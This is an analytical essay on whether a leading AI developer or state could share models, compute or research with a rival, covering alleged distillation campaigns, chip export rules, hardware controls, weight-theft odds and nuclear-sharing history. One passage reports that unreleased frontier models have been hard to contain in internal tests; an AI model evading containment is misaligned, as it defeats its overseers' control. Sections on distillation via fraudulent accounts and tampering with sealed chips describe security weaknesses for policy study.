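In 2026, US developers repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October the alleged total, now including Alibaba, was at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP,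 a US technology policy group. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

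These figures come from the accusers and count exchanges, which are a poor measure of how much capability was transferred. SCSP also tracks the gap between the best US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, so the gap widened during the alleged distillation. Distillation may have kept it from widening further, but SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks can't separate that effect from good Chinese engineering.

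Under an agreement, the leader would know who its customer was and could watch a single account instead of hunting through thousands of false ones. But a partner with a legitimate reason to send millions of requests could hide distillation among them much more easily. The agreement could forbid training on the answers, but the training would happen on the rival's own computers, where the leader couldn't see it.

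The usual defences against distillation would also make a deal to share access harder to trust. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to subtly alter their responses to accounts they suspect of distillation, to make them less useful for training. A rival that had given up its own AI programme in return for access would have reason to wonder whether the responses it received had been altered.

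Third parties can gain from an interface by using a distilled copy of the model or by getting in through somebody else's account. Anthropic considers a distilled copy unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Every partner with access brings its own staff and contractors, who could be careless in the same way, although the leader can cut off an intruder once it notices one.

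### Rented compute and delivered chips

A rival that rents compute can train its own models, which it can't do through an interface. The data centre's owner can switch off the machines at any time, but it can't take back a model the rival has already trained and downloaded. Compute is useful only to those who know how to use it, which would protect the leader against most countries but not against China, whose developers are already close behind.

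Since 19 November 2026 the United States has restricted this kind of rental. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on shipping chips.

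The limit is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach it, whereas leading developers train on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several data centres linked to act as one. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

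An American company therefore couldn't promise a Chinese rival a large amount of compute without a license from the US government. The same rule, however, abolishes the export category for model weights, which the government created in January 2025 and said four months later it would not enforce. The change makes little practical difference, but it leaves model weights, the hardest transfer to reverse, without an export category of their own.

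Once chips are in the rival's territory, the leader cannot switch them off, and the rival can resell them. US conditions for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require buyers to screen their remote users and an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States. These checks establish what the chips are and who is supposed to use them, but not where the chips are a year later. Aarne and Petrie think the tighter US definitions of controlled chips from October 2023 worked well as definitions, because smuggling then largely replaced legal ways around the controls. Chips lose value as faster ones come out, so a bad decision to deliver them does most of its harm within a few years.

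A flexHEG could make delivered chips more like rented ones, since the leader could let a chip's licence to run lapse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a remote off switch has to rely on expiring licences because the owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so could block an order to stop but couldn't forge a new licence. The chip could also check its location by timing messages to a trusted computer nearby. A quick reply proves the chip is close, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The check usually identifies only the country, but that is enough to reveal most smuggling.

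None of this technology is ready. Its designers hoped it would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described it as conceptual and its timetable as uncertain. A deal signed this year would therefore have to rely on inspectors and customs officers.

### Research knowledge

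The most valuable research knowledge can be short enough for an engineer to remember, such as a way of choosing training data or the news that an expensive experiment failed and isn't worth repeating. Export controls on chips cannot stop this knowledge from spreading.

Suppose the leader has five times as much compute as its rival, and its methods get four times as much capability out of each chip. Its effective advantage is then twenty to one. If it shares its methods, the advantage falls to five to one, even though the rival has gained no chips. Quadrupling the rival's compute would have the same effect.

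RAND, a US research institute, has drawn up a scheme for protecting such knowledge, with five levels of security and a list of 44 ways an attacker might obtain it. An earlier study, summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, found 38 ways to obtain weights. These counts don't show which is easier to steal, but knowledge is probably harder to guard, because a developer can confine its weights to a few locked-down machines, while hundreds of staff need to know its methods to do their jobs. Some of them will leave for other companies, which will benefit from what they know without having signed any agreement.

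The spread of know-how is also the hardest to leave out of a deal. Inspectors who check a training run need to see some of how it works, and engineers on a joint project learn from each other all day. People who have mastered current methods are much better prepared to understand the next ones, even after the current ones become obsolete. The leader can send the partner's engineers home at any time, but they will keep most of the value of what they learned.

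### The arithmetic of stolen weights

Once a rival has a model's weights, the leader can only withhold newer versions. That limits how long the rival can keep up, but the version it already has remains just as capable.

Each copy of the weights also gives thieves another target. If each site has a probability p of theft each year, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft from n sites over t years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. At 2% a year, the chance of a theft over three years is 6% for one site and 26% for five. A single theft is enough to spread the weights, because the thief can copy them without limit.

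The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work in that figure. Five sites that run the same software may all have the same flaw, and then they tend to fail together. This reduces the chance of *at least one* theft, because the failures coincide instead of being spread out. On the other hand, partners will not all be equally careful, and a thief can look for the weakest. Both effects are large:

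| Copies of the weights | Chance of at least one theft in three years |
|---|---|
| One site at 2% a year | 6% |
| Five sites at 2%, all of the risk from a shared flaw | 6% |
| Five sites at 2%, half of the risk from a shared flaw | 17% |
| Five sites at 2%, independent | 26% |
| Five independent sites, four at 2% and one at 10% | 43% |

The last row is probably the most realistic warning. If a leader shares its weights with four partners, the main risk is a leak from the partner with the weakest security, and improving the leader's own security won't reduce that risk much. The partners may also have less reason to take care, because if the model turns up on the black market, nobody may be able to prove whose copy it was.

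The 2% figure is invented and may be far too low for attacks by governments. Security reviews have placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels for protecting weights, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on a *Financial Times* article of 4 December. Another account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places both companies below the third level. That level keeps out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines the fifth level as one that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable intelligence services.

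Poor security at the leader's own site weakens the case against sharing, at least when the thieves are governments. If the leader had a 20% chance each year of having its weights stolen, the chance of theft over three years would be 49% even without sharing. Sharing with four partners, each with a 2% annual risk, would raise that to 60%. That is an increase of 11 percentage points, compared with 20 when the leader's own annual risk was 2%. Giving the weights to a rival also changes less than it seems to if the rival could probably steal them anyway.

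But this argument doesn't extend to criminals and terrorists. If the leader's defences keep them out, their best chance of obtaining the model is through a partner with weaker defences. Criminals may also sell stolen weights, which a government would have every reason to keep to itself. The leader should therefore set a partner's security standard before sending anything, and base it on the thieves it is most worried about.

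### Keeping a model on approved chips

A flexHEG might let a rival run the leader's model without being able to copy it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* uses the term controlled deployment for a rule that powerful models may run only on approved chips and with particular safeguards in place. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Each approved chip has a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key.
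2. The leader uses the public keys to encrypt the weights for particular chips in the rival's data centre. No other device can decrypt them.
3. The secure component on each chip blocks any attempt to send the decrypted weights to an unapproved device or to run the model without its safeguards.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could allow states to share a model securely but irrevocably. The rival could use it in complete privacy, and the leader couldn't take it back. That would suit a rival that feared being cut off as soon as it had dismantled its own programme. But the leader would lose the two main advantages of an interface, since it could neither see what the rival was doing nor stop it. If researchers discovered a year later that the model could help design a weapon, the leader would have no remedy. An expiring licence would let the leader end the rival's access, but the rival would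 then have reason to fear being cut off again.

Another weakness is that extracting a finished model may require tampering with only one chip, whereas training a forbidden model requires tampering with a large number, as Aarne and Petrie point out. Suppose each chip has a one in a million chance a year of being broken open. A rival with 100,000 chips would then have about a 10% chance of extracting the weights within a year. The rival owns the building the chips are in, so it can also keep trying.

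Random checks have the same problem. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one chip in every thousand from the production line has a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, it has only a 0.1% chance of catching a single compromised device. Controlled deployment therefore depends on how well the chips resist tampering, which Aarne and Petrie consider the least mature part of the design.

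Even if the chips worked perfectly, the model's answers would have to leave them to be useful. The rival could still train its own model on those answers, and the privacy of the arrangement would make this harder to notice. The chips also cannot detect what an answer will be used for, because a bank checking its software for flaws asks much the same questions as a criminal looking for ways to attack that software.

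### Limiting what the rival can run

A more modest use of the same technology would be to give the rival chips that run only approved models. Authorities would sign a list of these models, each with its safeguards. The rival would get the benefits of existing AI but couldn't use the chips to train a more powerful system.

Deciding which models to approve is difficult. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns against irrevocable approval, because people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. Users might also get around a limit on model size by combining several permitted models into a larger system, since a chip running one of them could not easily detect the others. A rival could also use thousands of copies of an approved model to research better training methods, then test the results on its own chips.

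The leader could instead share something less dangerous, such as a narrow model that forecasts the weather or reads medical scans. Many narrow models carry almost no risk, although one that only designs proteins could be more useful to a bioterrorist than a general assistant. But the low-risk models would do little for a government worried about permanent inferiority.

### Splitting the key

Several parties can share custody of weights without any of them being able to use the weights alone. The leader encrypts the weights, splits the decryption key into pieces and gives one to each party. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key so that a chosen number of pieces is enough to recover it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

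The simplest version requires two pieces and uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The leader picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret. A line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, so one holder alone can't find the secret. Real systems use arithmetic that makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with only one point. To require three pieces instead of two, the leader uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

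Splitting the weights into pieces held at different sites protects stored weights very well. Suppose five sites each have a 6% chance of losing their piece over three years, independently, and a thief needs any three. The thief has about a 0.2% chance of getting enough pieces, compared with 26% if each site held a complete copy. Shared custody could even be safer than keeping the file at a single site. The main remaining danger is that three holders decide to combine their pieces, so the leader would have to choose the holders carefully.

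However, splitting the key does not protect weights in use. To run the model, someone has to reassemble the key and decrypt the weights inside a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data that stays encrypted or split, but these are much too slow for everyday use of a frontier model. Splitting therefore suits a reserve copy that everyone hopes never to need, while a rival that wants to use the model every day needs an interface or sealed chips.

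### What a recipient could already download

How much dangerous capability a deal spreads depends on what people could get without it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and China has embraced such models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The best of them are months behind the frontier. If the leader gives a rival a model weaker than these, it adds almost nothing to what the rival, or anyone who steals the model, can already get.

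The index that SCSP uses gives a rough measure of the gap between US and Chinese models. It scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. The best US model scored about 142 in January 2025, and Fable 5 was in use by September 2026, so the US frontier rose about 21 points in at most 20 months. At that pace, five points take less than five months. The lag may be even shorter for some dangerous skills. Ruberry reported that Anthropic has warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivals Claude Mythos at hacking.

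A leader could therefore share a year-old model with little risk of proliferation as long as open-weight models keep up, but they might not. If the US agencies are right that distillation is central to how Chinese companies build their models, some of the capability that is freely available today was copied from frontier models. Better defences against distillation could leave open-weight models further behind, which would make an old frontier model more dangerous to share.

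Sharing could even reduce the spread of dangerous capability. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols. For example, a rival country whose companies publish their model weights could agree to stop this in return for monitored use of the leader's model. The rival would gain some capability, but criminals and terrorists could no longer download new models from its companies. This would only work if the rival were willing and able to control those companies, and models already published would remain public.

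Sharing a model that its developer has not released, by contrast, would spread a great deal of capability, because nobody can download anything comparable. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for over 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents.

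Sharing the models would also spread the problem of controlling them. Mills reports that they have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. If their own developers struggle to contain them, each partner that ran a copy would face the same problem with less experience. The calculation for theft also applies to accidents. If each of five operators had a 2% chance of losing control each year, the chance of at least one such accident in three years would be 26%.

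Employees at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public. If the companies stopped, competitors would have no new outputs to distil, so open-weight models would probably fall further behind the leader's internal models. Sharing those internal models would then spread more capability than it would today. A rival asked to give up its own programme would also see the widening gap and would be unlikely to accept last year's model.

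## What shared nuclear programmes leaked and what they prevented

Since 1943, governments have shared nuclear technology in most of the ways that a leader in AI might share it, and historians have read many of the files. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains too little of the fissile kind, so a country has to enrich it, usually in centrifuges. Alternatively, it can make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Civilian power programmes use some of the same equipment, so a country that learns to fuel its own power stations also learns part of what it needs to make a bomb.

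### A British veto over the American bomb

In 1941, British scientists were ahead of the Americans and concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. By 1943 the US Manhattan Project was far larger than the British effort, and Britain wanted to join it. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms on 19 August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), as published by Atomic Archive, committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. Britain gained this veto and a great deal of know-how, but gave up its claim to commercial benefits after the war by letting the US President decide its share.

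Britain had to give its consent only once. At the end of April 1945, its military representative in Washington warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer on using the bomb. Churchill approved its use against Japan on 1 July, and the representative passed on his approval three days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The first test explosion was twelve days away, so the veto did not delay the Americans.

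A wider debate in London might have taken longer. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) found that Churchill's three main lieutenants on atomic matters all had reservations about how the Americans planned to use the bomb. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, suggested to the US Secretary of War on his own initiative that Japan be given 48 hours' warning. But Churchill had kept the project from most of his cabinet and from his military chiefs, so few people knew enough to object. Hymans also finds it hard to imagine that Britain could have blocked a determined United States. Britain was a junior ally in the same war, with little reason to refuse or power to enforce a refusal, so this case is a poor guide to how a rival would use a veto.

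### How Britain lost its veto

Britain had stopped its own wartime bomb work to join the American project, and in 1946 Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that this sacrifice entitled it to American help with a new programme. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* records President Truman's reply that the promise of "full and effective cooperation" he had signed in November 1945 covered only basic science. In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which ended most of the remaining technical exchange. Congress had passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement.

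Leading members of Congress learned of the veto in 1947 and wanted to end it. An American official told two senators that the veto existed partly because Britain feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe. Forrestal noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that one of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, was ready to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the US government did not achieve its aims, including an end to the veto, in the coming talks.

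A new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement on 7 January 1948. The United States secured two years of uranium production from the Belgian Congo, then the main source, and a claim on most of Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Britain got a limited exchange of information. Under Secretary of State Lovett assured a congressional committee that even this exchange favoured the Americans (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

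The episode should worry any rival considering trading its own programme for a say in the leader's. Britain lost its veto and most of its access within three years of the war's end, despite being a close ally with a signed agreement. But the Americans could not take back what British scientists had learned. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It relied heavily on people who had worked in the Manhattan Project, and tested the weapon in October 1952.

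### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

The agreement's worst leak came through the scientists Britain sent to America and did not involve the veto. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb project in 1941. He was already spying for Moscow when he went to America in late 1943. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to the Soviets to 1942, though other accounts put it a year earlier.

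General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on the British to vet their own people. The British security service, MI5, had one day to review Fuchs's case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Spy Who Changed the World*. Some MI5 officers already suspected him. Fuchs then worked at the Los Alamos laboratory on implosion, crushing a plutonium core with conventional explosives. He described the method to the Soviets and gave them a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions.

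The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, cites an estimate that Klaus Fuchs's spying brought this forward by between six months and two years. The historian David Holloway believes that espionage as a whole saved the Soviets months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes puts more weight on the money and manpower the Soviets saved by avoiding the Americans' dead ends. All three accounts imply that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without spying.

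Only part of that gain can be attributed to the decision to let Britain in. *Spies*, a history page from Los Alamos, names two other Soviet agents at the laboratory, the Americans Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. In 2019 Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified another American agent there, Oscar Seborer. Without the British mission, Moscow would still have had sources inside Los Alamos, though none as senior as Fuchs, and Fuchs could still have passed on what he learned in Britain. The decision also had benefits, since British scientists helped the Americans finish their own bomb and several of them led groups at Los Alamos.

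### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Two European enrichment ventures of the 1970s allow a more direct comparison between sharing technology and sharing only a financial stake. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the first, Urenco, under a treaty they signed in March 1970, and shared both its ownership and the centrifuge technology (UK government, *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge*, 1970). A British minister had told Parliament that a committee of the three governments would supervise safeguards, security and dealings with other countries (Hansard, 1969).

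Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO in 1972, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. That autumn he spent about two weeks at the Dutch enrichment site, helping translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers.

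According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a confidential Dutch government report concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge that FDO held, including parts of a very advanced design, the 4-M. The government left the 4-M out of the version it gave parliament, according to the same source, and the full text became public only in 2005. A partner in a joint project may have strong reasons to play down a leak on its own territory.

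By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium for weapons, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) describes how Khan's network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya's first purchase, in 1997, was enough for at least 220 centrifuges similar to Urenco's earliest model, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. Libya never enriched a useful amount of uranium with them and gave up its programme in 2003. Unlike Pakistan, it did not have Khan himself or a large team of engineers, and it could not buy them.

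Urenco made Khan's theft more valuable. One of the stolen designs, the G-2, was German, and Khan could read about it in the Netherlands because the partners had pooled their work. Pakistan based its second generation of centrifuges on that design. The theft could have happened without Urenco, because the Dutch had been developing centrifuges since the 1950s and would have needed contractors anyway.

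Pakistan had wanted a bomb since 1972 and might have got one without Khan. It had ordered a reprocessing plant from France, but France withdrew in 1978, and Pakistan had no suitable plutonium reactor of its own until 1998. Khan's theft may therefore have saved Pakistan ten years or more, compared with at most two years that the Soviet Union gained from Fuchs's help. The Soviets had many more physicists and a much larger industry, so they needed the stolen information less.

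It is harder to say what Urenco prevented. The partners put the German pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Until 1985, West Germany thus had a supply of fuel without a Urenco enrichment plant on its soil, at a time when many Europeans still feared a German bomb. No partner has used Urenco to make nuclear weapons, but Britain already had them, and West Germany had other reasons for restraint, including American protection.

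Urenco later found a way to share centrifuges without revealing how to make them. Plants in the United States and France receive the machines as sealed units, which their operators can run without opening. Urenco explains that treaties extended the original controls to these plants.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

The second venture, Eurodif, was a French-led company with partners in Italy, Spain and Belgium. Its plant at Tricastin, in southern France, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. In 1975 Iran, then under the Shah, acquired an indirect 10% stake. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant and was entitled to buy a tenth of the output, but France did not share the technology.

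After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear projects and stopped its payments to Eurodif. The company demanded compensation, while Iran demanded its loan back. In a December 1991 settlement, France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium. By the time Iran wanted the fuel, France held that the supply contract had expired.

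Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The grievance is partly fair, and other suppliers besides Eurodif also disappointed Iran. A German company refused to finish the reactors it had begun at Bushehr, and the United States cut off fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Any government with that experience might want its own supply.

However, Iran had cancelled its own order first, and the dates also weaken the explanation. Iran told international inspectors that it began its centrifuge programme in 1985, when it was at war with Iraq and its dispute with France was mostly about money. It bought centrifuge designs through Khan's network in 1987, then concealed much of the programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2015 the inspectors concluded that Iran had also run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003. A shortage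 of reactor fuel explains neither the secrecy nor the weapons work. Eurodif probably made enrichment easier to defend at home and abroad, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the programme.

Iran paid to join Eurodif and expected fuel as well as profits, so the deal was not a pure payout. After twelve years of dispute, Iran recovered its money with interest, but its right to fuel turned out to be worthless. This outcome is mildly encouraging for payouts, and less so for access that a supplier can cut off.

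Eurodif gave Iran no enrichment technology. Iran got that technology from Khan, whose designs came from Urenco, so a leak from a neighbouring venture undid France's caution.

### The statistics of civilian nuclear aid

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from the second half of the twentieth century. He found that countries with such agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced military threats. Nearly 80% of the countries that began weapons programmes had received civilian aid first.

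That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because such agreements were very common. It also doesn't show whether the aid or the interest in weapons came first. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want a bomb. Civilian aid goes to 16 of those 20 and to 32 of the other 80, and it doesn't change any country's plans. If a quarter of the countries that want a bomb start a programme, four of the 48 recipients will do so (8.3%), compared with one of the 52 others (1.9%). Aid would seem to more than quadruple the risk even though it had no effect.

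This selection problem can also make aid look safer than it is in a simple comparison, because suppliers may refuse to help the countries they most distrust. Fuhrmann used a statistical model that allowed aid and the pursuit of weapons to influence each other. Such a model needs a factor that affects who gets aid but has no other connection with weapons, and convincing examples are rare.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) studied a much narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers help with designing a weapon or building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and large transfers of weapons-grade material. Kroenig found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. About a dozen countries have received it, and four of them now have the bomb: China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Of the well over 150 countries that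 did not receive it, only six have built one.

The gap is large, but selection again explains some of it. North Korea made its first bombs with plutonium from its own reactor, so Pakistani help with enrichment was not decisive. Soviet help to China is a stronger example. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build a bomb, stopped helping in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China kept the knowledge, as Britain had after losing its partner, and tested a weapon in 1964.

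Fuhrmann, Kroenig and three other researchers debated these findings in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth and colleagues, 2010). The critics doubted that ordinary civilian agreements cause proliferation, because some agreements lead to very little trade and because a government's motives may explain its interest in both reactors and bombs. Kroenig maintained that the danger lay in sensitive assistance. Fuhrmann answered that civilian programmes also train scientists and make a later weapons programme cheaper.

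*Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), supports a version of Fuhrmann's view. They studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the production and handling of reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. One would expect this if the relevant skills matter more than nuclear aid in general, much of which goes to medicine and farming.

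In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes and found that the link between these programmes and weapons was weaker than most people assumed. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts scrutiny, and a country that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions.

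Canada supplied similar research reactors to India and Taiwan. India promised to use its reactor peacefully but used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. When a Taiwanese scientist revealed a secret weapons effort, the United States forced Taiwan to shut its reactor down in 1988. Taiwan depended on the United States for protection and nuclear fuel, whereas India was much freer to act alone.

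Some studies count signed agreements, while others count sensitive transfers, IAEA projects or power programmes, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The evidence of proliferation risk is strongest for help with making fissile material and weakest for nuclear power in general. Even the evidence on fissile material rests on very few cases, since only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own.

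### Civilian technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made this kind of aid part of a bargain. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and required members that could help them develop it to do so.

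In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them, according to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). Stafford and Trager think civilian aid helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without them.

It is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves. Governments that did not want a bomb gave up little by joining, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which did want one, stayed out. Many members also had American or Soviet protection. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes after joining. North Korea made a separate deal with the United States in 1994, but announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A member can leave with only three months' notice and keep its trained engineers.

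Stafford and Trager use the treaty as a template for a deal between a leader and a rival in AI. In their mathematical model, the leader shares some discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Cash can fail because a rival paid a lump sum can take the money and start racing again. Instalments can fail because of the commitment problem, since the leader will stop paying once the rival can no longer catch up.

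Shared technology avoids this problem because it keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. But it also gives the rival a short breakout time, so anyone who wants this stability has to accept some risk of breakout. In the model, when the stakes are high, a deal may work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

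### American bombs in allied countries

From the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in other NATO countries for those countries' aircraft and missiles to carry in a war. American soldiers guarded the weapons in peacetime, but not always well. Members of a congressional committee who toured European bases in late 1960 found allied fighters ready for take-off with American bombs already loaded. At one base the only safeguard against an unauthorised take-off was one American sentry with a rifle, who could hardly have stopped a determined pilot.

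Engineers proposed a coded lock inside the weapon, later called a permissive action link. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO in June 1962. They work roughly as follows:

1. A switch inside the bomb keeps the arming circuit open, so the bomb cannot detonate as designed.
2. The United States keeps the code that closes the switch and releases it only on the President's authority.
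3. In later versions, too many wrong codes disable the weapon.

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If a lock allowed ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have a one in 100,000 chance of opening it.

The coup attempt by part of the Turkish military in July 2016 showed why the locks matter. Analysts believe the United States kept several dozen nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey. After the coup failed, the Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off its outside power for about a week. There is no evidence that anyone tried to take the bombs, but if someone had taken them, the locks would have made them hard to use.

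A lock of this kind gives the owner of a stolen bomb time to respond, but skilled engineers could eventually take the bomb apart and recover the fissile material. Controlled deployment of AI models on sealed chips has the same weakness.

The NATO arrangement may have prevented some proliferation among allies. In 1957 and 1958, France, West Germany and Italy discussed making nuclear weapons together. The United States later proposed a joint fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries, but Moscow objected strongly to any German share in controlling it. By the mid-1960s Washington had let the plan lapse and instead offered its allies a committee to consult on nuclear policy. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

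West Germany was apparently satisfied with being consulted and hosting weapons it could not fire alone, though American troops on its soil probably reassured it more than either. These arrangements did not satisfy France, which tested its own bomb in 1960 and later left NATO's military command. All these countries were allies that relied on the United States for their defence. A rival that fears the leading power would get much less comfort from hosting a weapon that only that power could unlock.

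### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country that knows how to build a nuclear weapon still needs the fissile material for it. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told The Christian Science Monitor that getting this material is the hard part. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. Khan brought centrifuge drawings home to Pakistan, which then needed years to turn them into a working plant.

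Model weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a design for one, because the expensive part of the work is already done. Unlike plutonium, they can also be copied. A government that gives a partner 8 kilograms of plutonium has 8 kilograms less, and the partner cannot turn it into 80, but a partner given model weights could copy them for ten others within hours.

Copying also makes cheating harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors weigh material and check it against records to find any shortfall, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas no single number separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons typically need around 90%.

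Compute partly plays the role of fissile material, since model weights are useless without chips and inspectors can count chips. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the chips can be reused. Limits on compute could therefore more easily stop a thief from running a stolen model on a national scale than stop a small group from running one copy.

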